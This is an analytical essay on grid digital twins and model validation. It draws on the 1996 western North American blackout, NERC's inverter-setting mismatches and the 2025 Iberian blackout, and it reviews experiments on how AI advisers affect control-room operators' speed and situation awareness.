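On August 10, 1996, the power grid of western North America broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost 30,390 megawatts of supply. The utilities there shared a database of models, built from data each had provided, for planning and operational studies. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, ran the recorded sequence of events through a simulation that used this database, and the simulated grid stayed stable.

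The real sequence began at 3:42 p.m., when a line carrying 1,300 megawatts sagged close to a tree and tripped. Its power moved to other lines, some of which reached 115 percent of their thermal ratings, and voltages fell. About five minutes later two more lines failed, and the 13 generators at the McNary dam began to trip one after another. Power started swinging back and forth across the region roughly every four seconds. The swings grew, and 75 seconds after the first McNary generator tripped, the lines between Oregon and California disconnected.

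A direct-current line to southern California made the swings worse. Its converters, which change alternating current to direct current and back, were set to keep the power constant. As the voltage fell, they reached their limits at the bottom of each swing and recovered at the top, so the line's power began to swing too. This is interactive complexity in Perrow's sense. The standard model could not have shown it because its simplified controls kept the simulated line's power constant.

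Kosterev and colleagues made five changes before the simulation matched the recordings:

- They modelled the direct-current line and its controls in detail.
- They added the automatic system that tells generators to make up a shortfall. It had raised output at distant dams and put more stress on the lines.
- They stopped large steam generators from responding to low frequency, because many real ones do not respond that quickly.
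- They added the voltage controls and limits of plants on the lower Columbia River.
- They replaced the simple model of customer demand with one that included motors, because people were running air conditioners and irrigation pumps that Saturday.

Most of these changes added missing structure, so adjusting the database's existing numbers would not have been enough to repair it. With the changes, the simulation closely matched the recorded swings. Just before the break-up, damping was −7.62 percent in the recording and −6.35 percent in the simulation, where a negative value means the swings were growing.

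That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kosterev and colleagues already knew what the recordings showed when they chose the changes. They had good physical reasons for each one, but only a later disturbance could test whether the new model predicted anything. In the slides *System Model Validation* (2013), Kosterev said that engineers can tune the demand models to reproduce past events accurately, but that the models predict future behaviour "only in principle, and not in detail". The fixed 10 K correction has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

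The blackout led to regular checks. According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), the western grid's coordinating body began requiring performance tests of power plants, with mandatory updates every five years.

### Solar and wind plants that did not match their models

Solar panels, batteries and most new wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current. An inverter's software determines how it responds to a fault, so two plants that look identical can behave differently because of one setting. A plant is said to "ride through" a brief disturbance if it keeps running.

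The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, has investigated many failures to ride through disturbances. Its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) covers an event on August 16, 2016, when faults caused by the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California led solar plants to cut 1,200 megawatts. Bauer (2023), in *Blue Cut Fire and Canyon 2 Fire Disturbance Analyses*, counts 26 solar developments with inverters from ten manufacturers. About 700 megawatts tripped because inverters measured a frequency below 57 hertz during the fault, although the grid's actual frequency stayed close to the normal 60.

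Texas had its first such event on May 9, 2021, near Odessa. NERC's *May/June 2021 Odessa Disturbance* reports that plants up to 200 miles from the fault together lost more than 1,100 megawatts of solar output. ERCOT (2022), which operates most of the Texas grid, put the solar loss in a larger 2022 event at 1,709 megawatts across 14 sites. In *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?*, NERC engineer Alex Shattuck reports that when NERC analysed the 2022 event, it found that none of the models of the plants involved could recreate its own plant's behaviour.

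NERC (2025) counts ten large disturbances of this kind since 2016, with nearly 15,000 megawatts of unexpected losses in total. About 10,000 megawatts of that came between 2020 and 2024. To find out why the models failed, NERC asked owners for the settings installed in the field. For 150 plants, it compared these settings with the owners' own model files and with the shared model of the whole interconnected grid. The table gives the percentage of values that matched:

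| Setting | Field and owner's file | Owner's file and shared model | Field and shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to frequency | 87 | 84 | 87 |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 40 | 45 | 30 |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 41 | 70 | 46 |
| Frequency at which it starts to raise output | 42 | 68 | 35 |
| Frequency at which it starts to cut output | 40 | 70 | 33 |
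| Low voltage that triggers ride-through mode | 38 | 69 | 27 |
| High voltage that triggers ride-through mode | 52 | 66 | 37 |

The shared model was usually right about whether a plant would respond to a change in frequency, but usually wrong about how it would respond. For most settings, the model files matched each other much better than they matched the settings in the field, so an engineer who checked the shared model against the owner's file could easily have concluded that both were correct.

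A match rate doesn't show how far apart the mismatched values were, and some small differences may be harmless. NERC relied on owners to report the field settings, and many struggled to find the information, so some mismatches may be reporting errors. But an owner who doesn't know a plant's settings can't keep its digital twin accurate.

Some of the errors came from stale data. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, an alert issued on May 20, 2025, asks owners to ensure that software updates do not reset a plant's controls to factory defaults. Other errors came from generic models. In slides for NERC, Quint describes how models with default values, or values fitted to small-disturbance tests, end up in the shared model. A model that fits a small test may still be wrong about a large fault, just as the corrected cooler was right at 1 megawatt and wrong at 1.2.

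There has been some improvement. ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that ride-through events in Texas stayed under 500 megawatts in 2025. One year is a short record, since the size of an event depends partly on where faults happen to occur. The same minutes mention plant controllers that malfunctioned during faults because they measured frequency incorrectly, nine years after Blue Cut. The modelling problem now affects demand as well. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (May 4, 2026) called for action on computing facilities such as data centres, which can also disconnect suddenly.

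### What recent twins check

Accounts of new digital twins often assume that the model is accurate. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026) says that digital twins give operators "comprehensive, up-to-date information about all grid components". NERC's comparison suggests that they don't yet do so, at least for plants with inverters.

The digital twin of the 60-kilovolt network on the Danish island of Bornholm has better data than most. *Digital Twin for Real-Time Security Assessment and Flexibility Activation* (2026) reports that the team built it from the network company's detailed records and feeds it real-time smart-meter measurements. The model stops at the substations that feed the local 10-kilovolt networks and represents everything below each one as a single net power flow. This keeps it fast but can hide offsetting changes. If 3 megawatts of rooftop solar shut down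 just as a factory stopped using 3 megawatts, the net flow would not change, and the twin would underestimate the demand that would return when the factory restarted.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes an assistant for transmission operators that, like eGridGPT, combines a language model with a digital twin. Its software rejects badly formed requests before any calculation starts, numbers each result, and lists the results with their units, times and the calculation that produced them, so an operator can check that the language model has reported the twin's output faithfully.

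But the design treats the twin's calculations as the "ground-truth" layer, and these checks cannot show whether the twin matches the grid. If someone has entered the wrong rating for a line, the assistant will report the wrong overload, and the audit trail will still be complete. Kroposki leaves open how to validate such assistants, and proposes connecting them to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' test hardware and to real-world data.

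### One model for everyone

Sharing a model removes disagreements, including useful ones. In the earlier example, the planners had a limit of 500 megawatts for a line and the control room had the correct limit of 450. That conflict would have led somebody to check. If everyone uses one model and it has the old limit, the plan, the control-room display and the neighbour's study will all agree, and the line could overload.

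In 1996, each of the western utilities could have run the same study on the shared database and received the same reassuring answer, so agreement between them would have been no evidence that the grid was safe. A twin adds another risk if everyone acts on its predictions. The National Academies warn that interactions among a twin, its plant and the people using it may create new instabilities. For instance, two neighbouring operators may overload a line if they see the same spare capacity on it and both move power onto it.

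Supporters of sharing can reply that more people will be looking for errors, and that a correction reaches everyone at once. This happened after the 1996 blackout, when engineers from many utilities helped prepare the data for the new simulation and the utilities adopted its model changes for their own studies on an interim basis. MRO, a regional reliability organisation in the middle of the continent, also argues in *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* that the inverter problems need a team approach because no single party can solve them alone.

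But since then, the shared model's settings have often differed from those in the field, even though many companies had access to it. MRO's *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies* attributes many of the problems to a lack of ownership, accountability and technical rigour. Extra users do little good if each assumes that someone else has checked the numbers. Even finding a fault may not get it fixed. Of the 14 solar sites that lost output in Texas in 2022, nine had also done so in 2021, and NERC's published report on the first event had identified eight of those nine.

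Having more people check the digital twin helps if they compare it with the plant itself. A plant owner can read the settings on an inverter, and a neighbouring operator can compare the modelled flow on a shared line with its own meter. If they compare the shared model only with other files, those files may contain the same errors.

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has now made some of these comparisons compulsory. Its *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (February 2026) approved separate definitions of verification, which means confirming from documents that a model's structure and settings represent the equipment, and validation, which means comparing the model's results with measurements. Planners must compare their system model with the grid's real behaviour at least once every 24 months, and the models that companies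 submit for operations must be consistent with those they submit for planning. This is an improvement on NERC's 2025 alert, whose recommended actions were voluntary. However, a software update can make a model wrong within hours, and the next required comparison may be up to two years away.

### A validation that could settle the question

A twin's fit to everyday readings is weak evidence that it matches the plant, because a fixed correction can produce that fit. A better test would start with the settings. Engineers could visit randomly chosen plants and compare the installed values with the twin's, without relying on the owner's files. This need not be expensive. If only 27 percent of plants matched, as NERC found for the low-voltage setting, the chance that five randomly chosen plants would all match would be about one in 700. If 60 plants all matched, the engineers could be 95 percent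 confident that fewer than 5 percent of the rest were wrong.

They would also have to test the twin's predictions under changed conditions. A small, deliberate change is safe but may reveal little. If they raised the cooler's load by 5 percent, the true temperature difference would be 52.5 K, and the twin with the fixed correction would predict 52 K. The plant's thermometers might not detect that half-degree error.

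Large disturbances reveal much more, but nobody wants to cause one. In the FERC case, several grid operators wanted owners of older plants to supply detailed models of fast electrical behaviour, even where the manufacturer no longer supported them. NERC replied that developing such models would require owners to stress their plants deliberately, which could endanger the grid, and that planners could instead use generic models with settings from similar plants. FERC agreed with NERC. The decision is reasonable for safety, but it means planners will model some of the plants they know least about with settings from other plants.

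The remaining option is to learn from disturbances that happen anyway. The twin's developers would save a dated copy of the model at regular intervals, so that nobody could adjust it after an event. After each disturbance, they would give that copy only the initial fault and the last measurements before it, then use it to predict which plants tripped and how voltage and frequency changed. Kosterev and colleagues entered the recorded sequence of events, which suited their aim of explaining the blackout. A forecasting test has to leave out the later failures, because an operator would not know about them yet.

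The developers should run the old planning model on the same events to see whether continual updating improved the predictions. They should also report dangerous errors separately, especially when the twin predicted that the system would stay within a limit and it did not. One company may see only a few large disturbances in several years, so it would need recordings from other companies to get a meaningful result. In 2023, FERC told NERC to require recording equipment at plants with inverters, which should make those recordings easier to get.

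## Is there time for people to act? The Iberian blackout of 2025

An accurate prediction helps operators only if it arrives while they can still act on it. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 is a good case to study because the final collapse took less than 90 seconds, but the grid had behaved unusually all morning. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours.

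ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the blackout to several factors acting together, with no single root cause. The blackout was the first in Europe caused by voltage that was too high.

### Why losing generators raised the voltage

Alternating current involves two kinds of power. Active power, measured in megawatts, runs motors and heats homes. Reactive power, measured in megavars, moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields around its equipment. Voltage rises where reactive power is in surplus and falls where it is in short supply. A high-voltage line always produces some reactive power, but the more current it carries, the more reactive power it uses up. A lightly loaded line therefore raises the voltage, and a heavily loaded one lowers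 it.

To absorb the surplus reactive power, Spain relied on conventional power stations, which were meant to respond to the voltage, and on shunt reactors, large coils that operators switch on and off by hand. Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was. At the highest ratio Spain used, a plant producing 500 megawatts would absorb about 100 megavars.

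When such a plant disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power. The lines that carried its output are then less loaded, so they consume less reactive power too. Both effects raise the voltage, which can make protective equipment disconnect the next plant.

Whether this loop stops depends on how strongly plants react. Suppose losing 100 megawatts raises the voltage by 1 kilovolt, and each extra kilovolt disconnects another 80 megawatts. The successive losses are then 100, 80, 64 and so on, and their total levels off at 500 megawatts. But if each kilovolt disconnects 120 megawatts, every loss is larger than the one before, and the cascade keeps growing.

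### How the grid collapsed

At 12:03 p.m., power and voltage on the Iberian grid began to oscillate about once every 1.6 seconds. The Spanish government's report on the blackout records voltage swings of nearly 33 kilovolts at one substation in Extremadura, in the southwest. At 12:19 a slower oscillation followed, in which the Iberian grid swung against the centre of the European grid about once every five seconds.

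Operators in Spain and France responded with measures they had agreed on in advance. They cut exports to France, connected more lines within Spain, and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry a fixed amount of power. The oscillations died away. But the lower exports reduced the load on the lines, and the extra lines produced reactive power, so the voltage rose.

The oscillations had also lowered the voltage at times, and operators had disconnected shunt reactors to raise it. The government's report lists eight reactors switched off between 12:04 and 12:24, and five switched on between 12:26 and 12:28. At 12:32, only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use.

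By 12:30 the grid looked calm. Voltages on the 400-kilovolt network were between 410 and 420 kilovolts and falling, well below the Spanish limit of 435. At 12:32:00 they began to climb, and at one substation the voltage went from 413 to 428 kilovolts in 57 seconds. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, large renewable plants had cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and smaller wind and solar units had lost another 208. Demand on the local networks rose by about 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop solar systems disconnected. The rest happened very quickly:

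| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, losing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces begin to disconnect, losing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are gone |
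| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting to France |

Automatic equipment cut off customers when the frequency fell, as its designers intended. But this reduced the load on the lines further and may have pushed the voltage higher. The direct-current link also kept sending power to France from a grid that was running short, because operators had fixed its flow to damp the oscillations. Both measures are examples of Perrow's interactive complexity, since each was a sensible response to one problem but made another worse.

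The first trip would have been especially hard to anticipate from a control room. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) gives the voltage on the transmission side of the Granada transformer as 417.9 kilovolts, within even Portugal's stricter 420-kilovolt limit. The voltage was probably too high on the other side of the transformer, in the network that collected power from the plants. Transformers can correct such a difference by changing their ratio, but they typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before the first adjustment.

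### Seconds to react and hours to prevent

The last alternating-current lines were lost 24 seconds after the Granada trip. No person could have worked out what was happening, chosen which shunt reactors to connect and connected them in that time. Even a perfect warning at 12:32:57 would have made no difference unless it had triggered an automatic response.

Automatic switching can work at this speed. In Sweden in 2022, 35 devices that control reactive power switched in quick succession during a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse. France automatically switches about half of its comparable equipment. The expert panel wants grid operators to automate their shunt reactors, which would loosen the coupling.

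There was much more time to prevent the cascade. Voltages began to vary more at about 9:00 and swung more widely from 10:30. At one point that morning they changed by about 45 kilovolts in five minutes, and protective equipment disconnected some large customers. The government's report lists five small oscillations before noon. Similar voltage swings had occurred on April 22 and 24, and on the 22nd the voltage in the southwest briefly passed 440 kilovolts.

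Alarms that depend on fixed limits could have missed much of this. The government's report finds that transmission voltages apparently stayed within Spain's wide permitted range until 12:30. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (gruizlegal, 2026) reprints the panel's finding that even during the collapse, Spanish voltages exceeded the threshold on the European incident classification scale for only 16 seconds, when the scale requires more than 30. A tool would have needed to track how fast the voltage was changing and how much capacity remained to control it.

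Operators would have needed a warning well before the collapse to start a gas plant in time. After the 12:19 oscillation, they looked for the power station in the south that could start soonest and help control the voltage. The fastest option, a gas plant that had shut down at 9:00 and was still warm, needed an hour and a half. It would have had to begin its startup by 11:02 to be running by 12:32. A forecast at 10:30 would have left about half an hour to decide, but one at noon would have been too late for gas.

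Hydroelectric plants can start faster. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that many large ones had shut down that morning in response to market prices and were available. The reports EPRI examined from the investigation did not explain why operators had not called on these plants.

### When the screen falls behind the grid

Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review. Both companies own power stations in Spain, and investigators were examining whether such stations had done enough to control the voltage, so both had an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator. EPRI says its review does not assign blame. It worked from the panel's factual report of October 2025, before the panel published its conclusions. EPRI's observations about control-room software are still useful because they rest mainly on how such software works.

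Contingency analysis typically runs every 5, 10 or 15 minutes. Spanish operators took more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage on the morning of the blackout. In one ten-minute period, EPRI counts 17 shunt reactors disconnected, five lines connected and two changes to the settings of direct-current links, or one change every 25 seconds on average.

At that rate, a tool that ran every five minutes would miss about 12 changes between runs. If each run took a minute, the results on the screen would be one to six minutes old, or about two to 14 changes behind. A tool that ran every 15 minutes could miss the entire burst. The operators would be looking at an analysis of an earlier state of the grid, and each new action would make it less relevant.

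This may not be what happened in Spain. Operators can often start an extra run, and some tools run automatically after a major change. EPRI found no public record of which tools the Spanish control room had or what they showed that day, including whether they predicted that damping the oscillations would raise the voltage so quickly. Without that record, outsiders can't tell whether the operators had no warning, had an outdated one, or had a good one and did not act on it.

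Faster software would help with outdated results. If calculation took up the whole five minutes, the 29-fold speedup that Puech and colleagues measured for GENCO on a large grid would cut it to about ten seconds. But a faster N-1 check might still have been falsely reassuring. Digital Substation reports that the operators' coordinated calculations had rated the grid N-1 secure throughout the morning. The voltage rise that led to the blackout, however, began with many small changes in output and demand rather than the loss of one major element.

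A more useful tool would have shown how much further the voltage could rise before plants started to disconnect. That margin was small in Spain, where the network could operate at up to 435 kilovolts and the rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age.

### What prediction could and could not have shown

Operators already had much of the information needed for a better forecast. They knew which lines and shunt reactors they were switching, how far they were cutting exports, and that renewable plants would absorb less reactive power if their output fell. A simulation could have combined these facts before each action, for example to compare the voltage after connecting five lines with the voltage after starting a hydroelectric plant instead.

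Operators might also have learned more about the oscillations. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, calculated that damping of the slower kind had dropped sharply when the 12:03 oscillation appeared. The panel later traced that oscillation to power converters in part of southern Spain. EPRI ran its own location software on recordings from 74 points on the grid, and the results pointed to the area around Mérida, in the southwest. These results are only indicative, because the plants had no suitable recorders. Still, running such software live might have given operators a reason to look for the source instead of only changing flows across the whole country.

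Faster analysis would not have helped where the models lacked facts, most clearly about rooftop solar. pv magazine reports that local network companies had no measured production data for generators below 1 megawatt. An AI tool could perhaps have estimated their output from the weather and past demand, but it would also have needed the voltages at which the generators would switch off. Two inverter manufacturers provided that kind of evidence only after the blackout. After rooftop systems helped cause a national blackout in Sri Lanka in February 2025, the grid's owner went door to door to collect records from thousands of inverters.

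The panel also found that protective equipment at some larger plants was set to act below the required voltage, and that some plants disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let them stay connected. Several large conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than they should have. But Red Eléctrica (2025) explains that its daily calculations always assumed every generator complied with the rules.

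In the earlier example, this assumption is the difference between losing 80 megawatts for each extra kilovolt and losing 120. A model with the lower figure predicts a cascade that stops by itself. Red Eléctrica has simulated April 28 with conventional generators following the voltage-control rules, and in that simulation the cascade did not happen. The company presents this as evidence that the generators were at fault. The result also suggests that a faster tool using the company's usual assumptions would probably have predicted that the grid was safe.

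The panel's recommendations mostly address these gaps. It wants operators to have a live view of the reactive power still available and more high-speed recorders that can detect and locate oscillations. It also calls for checks of plants' protection settings, urgent study of small generators that operators cannot observe, and a procedure for saving a common model of the European grid immediately after a major event. AI tools could use the information these measures provide but cannot replace the measures themselves.

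### Whether a forecast would have changed anything

The best evidence that a better forecast could have mattered is Red Eléctrica's decision not to replace an unavailable generator. On the evening of April 27, a generator in Andalusia that was due to help control the voltage became unavailable, and another unit covered for it overnight. On the morning of the 28th, Red Eléctrica ran security assessments and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. The grid then operated with the fewest large voltage-controlling generators of any day that year. Because the decision was based on those assessments, more accurate ones might have reversed it. The panel found in its simulations that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

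But the operators already knew that the south lacked voltage-controlling generators. Endesa gave EPRI recordings of calls between the transmission operator and the local network operator in the southwest. EPRI heard the transmission operators mention the shortage and say that the market's order of plants by price limited what they could add. The recordings don't show whether they believed they could override that order. If they thought they couldn't, another warning might have changed little.

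A specific forecast would plausibly be harder to set aside than a general worry about the south. A warning such as "Start this plant by 11:00 or the voltage may become uncontrollable at midday" would give an operator grounds to depart from the market schedule, provided the forecast was precise enough to justify the cost. EPRI also warns that modern grids increasingly fail with little early warning, a pattern it calls "break before leak", which would leave less time for such decisions in future.

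Red Eléctrica (2026) denies that any of its conduct could have caused the blackout and says the panel's final report supports this. That dispute is mainly about responsibility. The company could have followed every rule and still lacked a forecast that would have helped.

### Replaying the day

Investigators could test much of this by replaying the data from April 28. They would use the grid model as it stood on the 27th and give the software only the measurements that had reached the control room by each moment. They could then compare three versions:

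- The control room's own tools, running on their original schedule, would show what operators could have known at the time.
- The same model, rerun after every switching action, would show what extra speed was worth.
- A corrected model, with small solar systems and the plants' real protection settings, would show what the missing facts were worth.

The comparison could include a learned model if its developers had trained it only on data from before April 28. Otherwise, it might detect the blackout only because the blackout was in its training data. Every version would also have to be run on data from other days to show how often it gave a false alarm. Those days should include April 22 and 24, when the voltage swung sharply but did not cause a blackout.

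A replay of measurements can't show what operators would have done with a forecast. To test that, investigators could put experienced operators from other countries in a simulator, disguise the grid and the date, and give the forecast to only half of the crews. Once a crew started a plant that had stayed off in reality, the recorded data would no longer apply, and the simulator would have to calculate what followed. Before the test, investigators should therefore check that the simulator reproduces both the blackout and the near misses of the previous week, without adjusting it separately for each day.

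Gaps in the records are the main obstacle. EPRI argues that investigators of any blackout need the outputs of the control room's analysis tools from the start of the shift, along with the models, alarms, logs and audio. EPRI had high-speed recordings only from 11:00 onwards, too late to study the early oscillations. Researchers at the US laboratory NREL reported that official measurements were not public and that the recorders they could use near the trouble were offline. Some plant owners told the panel that they had no fault records, so part of the cascade may never be fully explained.

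Even an incomplete replay would be informative. If the old model produced a clear warning before 11:00 when run after every action, the problem was speed, and the optimists would have a strong case. If only the corrected model produced one, Spain would have gained more from inspecting plants and measuring rooftop solar than from faster software. If the simulator crews received a good forecast but still followed the market schedule, the remedy would be to give operators clearer authority to override the schedule.

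## Do operators with AI advice understand more?

*Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a five-hour barrage of alarms before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a rate that an operator can't manage effectively, and the rate at Milford Haven was 25 times that.

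If the two operators had split the alarms and spent five seconds on each, reading them would have taken the whole 11 minutes. The control system also showed a valve as open when it was shut, the reverse of Three Mile Island, where a light misleadingly suggested that an open valve was shut. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* adds that the screens gave no proper overview of the process, and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

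An AI adviser could spare operators much of this reading by naming the likely fault and suggesting the next step. They might then perform better, recovering the plant sooner or more often, and find the work less demanding. They might also understand the plant better, which they would show by diagnosing the fault and predicting the effect of their next action. Studies often merge these three outcomes, but one can improve without the others. An operator told to set a nitrogen valve to 40 percent might fix the pressure in half a minute and feel relaxed without knowing why the pressure fell.

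### Four versions of one control room

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested AI advice against simpler aids. They recruited 92 people to run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, and divided them into four groups of 23:

- One group had plain white alarms and paper procedures.
- Another had paper procedures and alarms coloured by priority.
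- Another had coloured alarms and on-screen procedures.
- The last had coloured alarms, on-screen procedures and an AI adviser.

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) sets out the design, in which alarms turned yellow, orange or red. The colours helped people decide what to read first but did not shorten the list, although the 2025 paper describes them as a way of filtering out non-critical alarms.

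Everyone faced the same three faults in the same order. In the pressure fault, the automatic control on the methanol tank failed and nitrogen stopped flowing in, so the operator had to set the flow by hand. In the nitrogen fault, the main supply failed. The operator had to switch to a slow-starting backup and adjust the pump to keep up the pressure. The cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off an alarm flood. Only a field worker could repair it, so the operator had to keep the reactor safe until the 18th minute.

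Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, explain how the adviser works. A model built from expert knowledge and the plant's physics estimates how likely each fault is, given the readings. It then calculates an expected utility for each action:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | readings)

Here h is a possible fault, P is its probability, and U is the value of taking action a if h is the real fault. Suppose the model assigns an 80 percent probability to a failed nitrogen supply and 20 percent to a faulty pressure gauge. If switching to the backup is worth 100 in the first case and 40 in the second, the expected utility of switching is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. If waiting is worth 0 in the first case and 90 in the second, the expected utility of waiting is 18. The adviser would recommend the switch and show a shortened procedure.

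A separate model, trained by trial and error, suggests the exact setting for a control. The screen shows that setting only if it falls within the range the first model supports. This is a sensible safeguard, but the calculation still covers only the faults the designers listed. If something else has gone wrong, the system may recommend the best action for a fault that hasn't happened. The experiment did not test this weakness, because the plant had written procedures for the faults.

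### What AI advice added to simpler aids

Amazu and colleagues had usable data from 87 people. They compared each group with the one that had one aid fewer, and found these main differences:

| Aid added | Pressure fault | Nitrogen fault | Cooling fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured alarms | Fewer alarms, more of them acknowledged | No clear difference | Fewer failures, reactor stable for longer |
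| On-screen procedures | Faster response | Fewer poor performances, but also fewer of the best | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms | Faster and more accurate action, milder consequences | More alarms acknowledged |

The AI group did better than the group with on-screen procedures on seven of 12 measures for the pressure fault and seven of 12 for the nitrogen fault. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance. But the share of people who failed to recover the plant did not differ detectably between the groups for either fault, so the advice mainly made people faster.

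In the alarm flood, the AI group differed on only one of ten measures, the number of alarms acknowledged. Acknowledging an alarm means pressing a button, so this is weak evidence of better control. The AI group also kept the reactor stable for a slightly shorter time, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.06). Coloured alarms gave the clearest benefit in the flood, reducing failures (p = 0.034), although Amazu and colleagues report that people who had coloured alarms set the cooling less accurately.

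Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success, in percent:

| Fault and model | No added aid | Coloured alarms | Plus on-screen procedures | Plus AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, Bayesian network | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| Pressure, logistic regression | 94 | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| Nitrogen, Bayesian network | 69 | 87 | 86 | 91 |
| Nitrogen, logistic regression | 79 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
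| Cooling, Bayesian network | 22 | 52 | 36 | 31 |
| Cooling, logistic regression | 31 | 38 | 43 | 45 |

For the alarm flood, the Bayesian network ranks coloured alarms with paper procedures well ahead, while the regression ranks AI advice first. The regression is less informative here because it treats the group as a number from one to four with a single coefficient. Its estimate therefore has to move in the same direction with each added aid, even if one aid helps and the next hurts. The Bayesian network doesn't have this limit, but its estimates are based on only about 20 people per group.

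The sample was also too small to rule out a useful effect of AI advice in a flood. If 36 percent of people succeed without the advice, two groups of 21 would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement only if the advice raised success to about 76 percent. AI advice helped with the simpler faults, but the experiment didn't show whether it helped in the flood.

Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25 and less than an hour of training on the plant. Experienced operators might gain less from step-by-step advice on familiar faults, but they might also be better at combining the advice with what they know. The advice could therefore be less or more useful to them than to these participants.

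### Speed is not understanding

While people worked, researchers tested their understanding by asking which alarm to check first, why an alarm had gone off, and what would change in the system after they acted. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 5. The questions are good because they cover all three of Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

The questions were worded differently for the AI group. According to Amazu and colleagues, that group was asked, among other things, what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear what to do and why. A participant could answer these by reading the suggestion box, without understanding the plant. The published group comparisons also leave out the scores on these questions, so they can't show whether AI advice improved diagnosis.

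Abbas and colleagues do compare scores for 47 people with and without the AI adviser. Their paper came out earlier, but it used the same simulator and faults and cites the same dataset, so it probably covers many of the same sessions and isn't independent confirmation. On average, the AI group acted faster, triggered fewer alarms and reported a lower workload, but the final consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups.

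The AI group also scored lower on both measures of situation awareness. Abbas and colleagues report this in the results and discussion sections, but they write in the abstract and conclusion that awareness increased. The detailed results deserve more weight but are hardly decisive, since the researchers report no significance test for the difference and average all three faults together.

One of the two awareness measures is also a poor guide to understanding. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate themselves after a task and combines their answers as

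SART = U − (D − S)

where U is how well they think they understood the situation, D is how demanding it was, and S is how much attention they could give it. Suppose a person rates these at 10, 15 and 18, for a score of 13. If an AI adviser cuts the perceived demand to 9 and changes nothing else, the score rises to 19, although the person understands no more than before. The formula mixes workload with understanding, so a higher score could reflect either.

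This matters for one result in the 2025 paper. When Amazu and colleagues added questionnaire scores to their regression, low SART scores became the strongest predictor of failure, while the scores from the researchers' questions were not retained in the model. People may know when they have lost track, but the timing of the questionnaire could also explain the result. They filled in SART after each run, when many would have known how it had gone, and a person who has just overheated a reactor will probably give a lower rating.

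More encouragingly, Abbas and colleagues found that people in the AI group who followed the suggested settings more closely scored higher on the researchers' questions. This may be partly circular, because the questions were partly about the suggestions. Eye tracking showed that some participants looked only at the AI's advice, some relied on the written procedures, and some used both. It would be useful to compare how well these three groups could explain the fault when the suggestion was hidden.

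Physiological measures can't establish whether operators understand more. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) studied heart rate, temperature, skin conductance and pupil size in 41 people with and without AI advice. Such measures may indicate effort or stress, but a calm operator can still have the wrong diagnosis.

Earlier research on nuclear plants has the same limitation. Abbas and colleagues describe a trial in which 32 graduate students used software to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The software cut errors and decision time by 25 percent each and reduced mental workload. Choosing the right procedure requires some diagnosis, but the software may have supplied it.

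### GridOptions at TenneT

TenneT's GridOptions provides evidence from people who run a real grid. It relieves overloaded lines by reconnecting them inside substations, where lines join metal bars called busbars. Opening the switch between two busbars splits the connection point, so power takes different routes through the network.

Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe a first version that covered nine controllable substations and planned the next day as follows:

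1. It rules out layouts that open more than three of these switches, or in which a single outage would cut off part of the grid.
2. It uses the fast DC method to calculate the power flows for every remaining layout through the day, with all elements working and with each single outage.
3. It keeps layouts that stay within the limits for long periods, so that operators need to switch less often.
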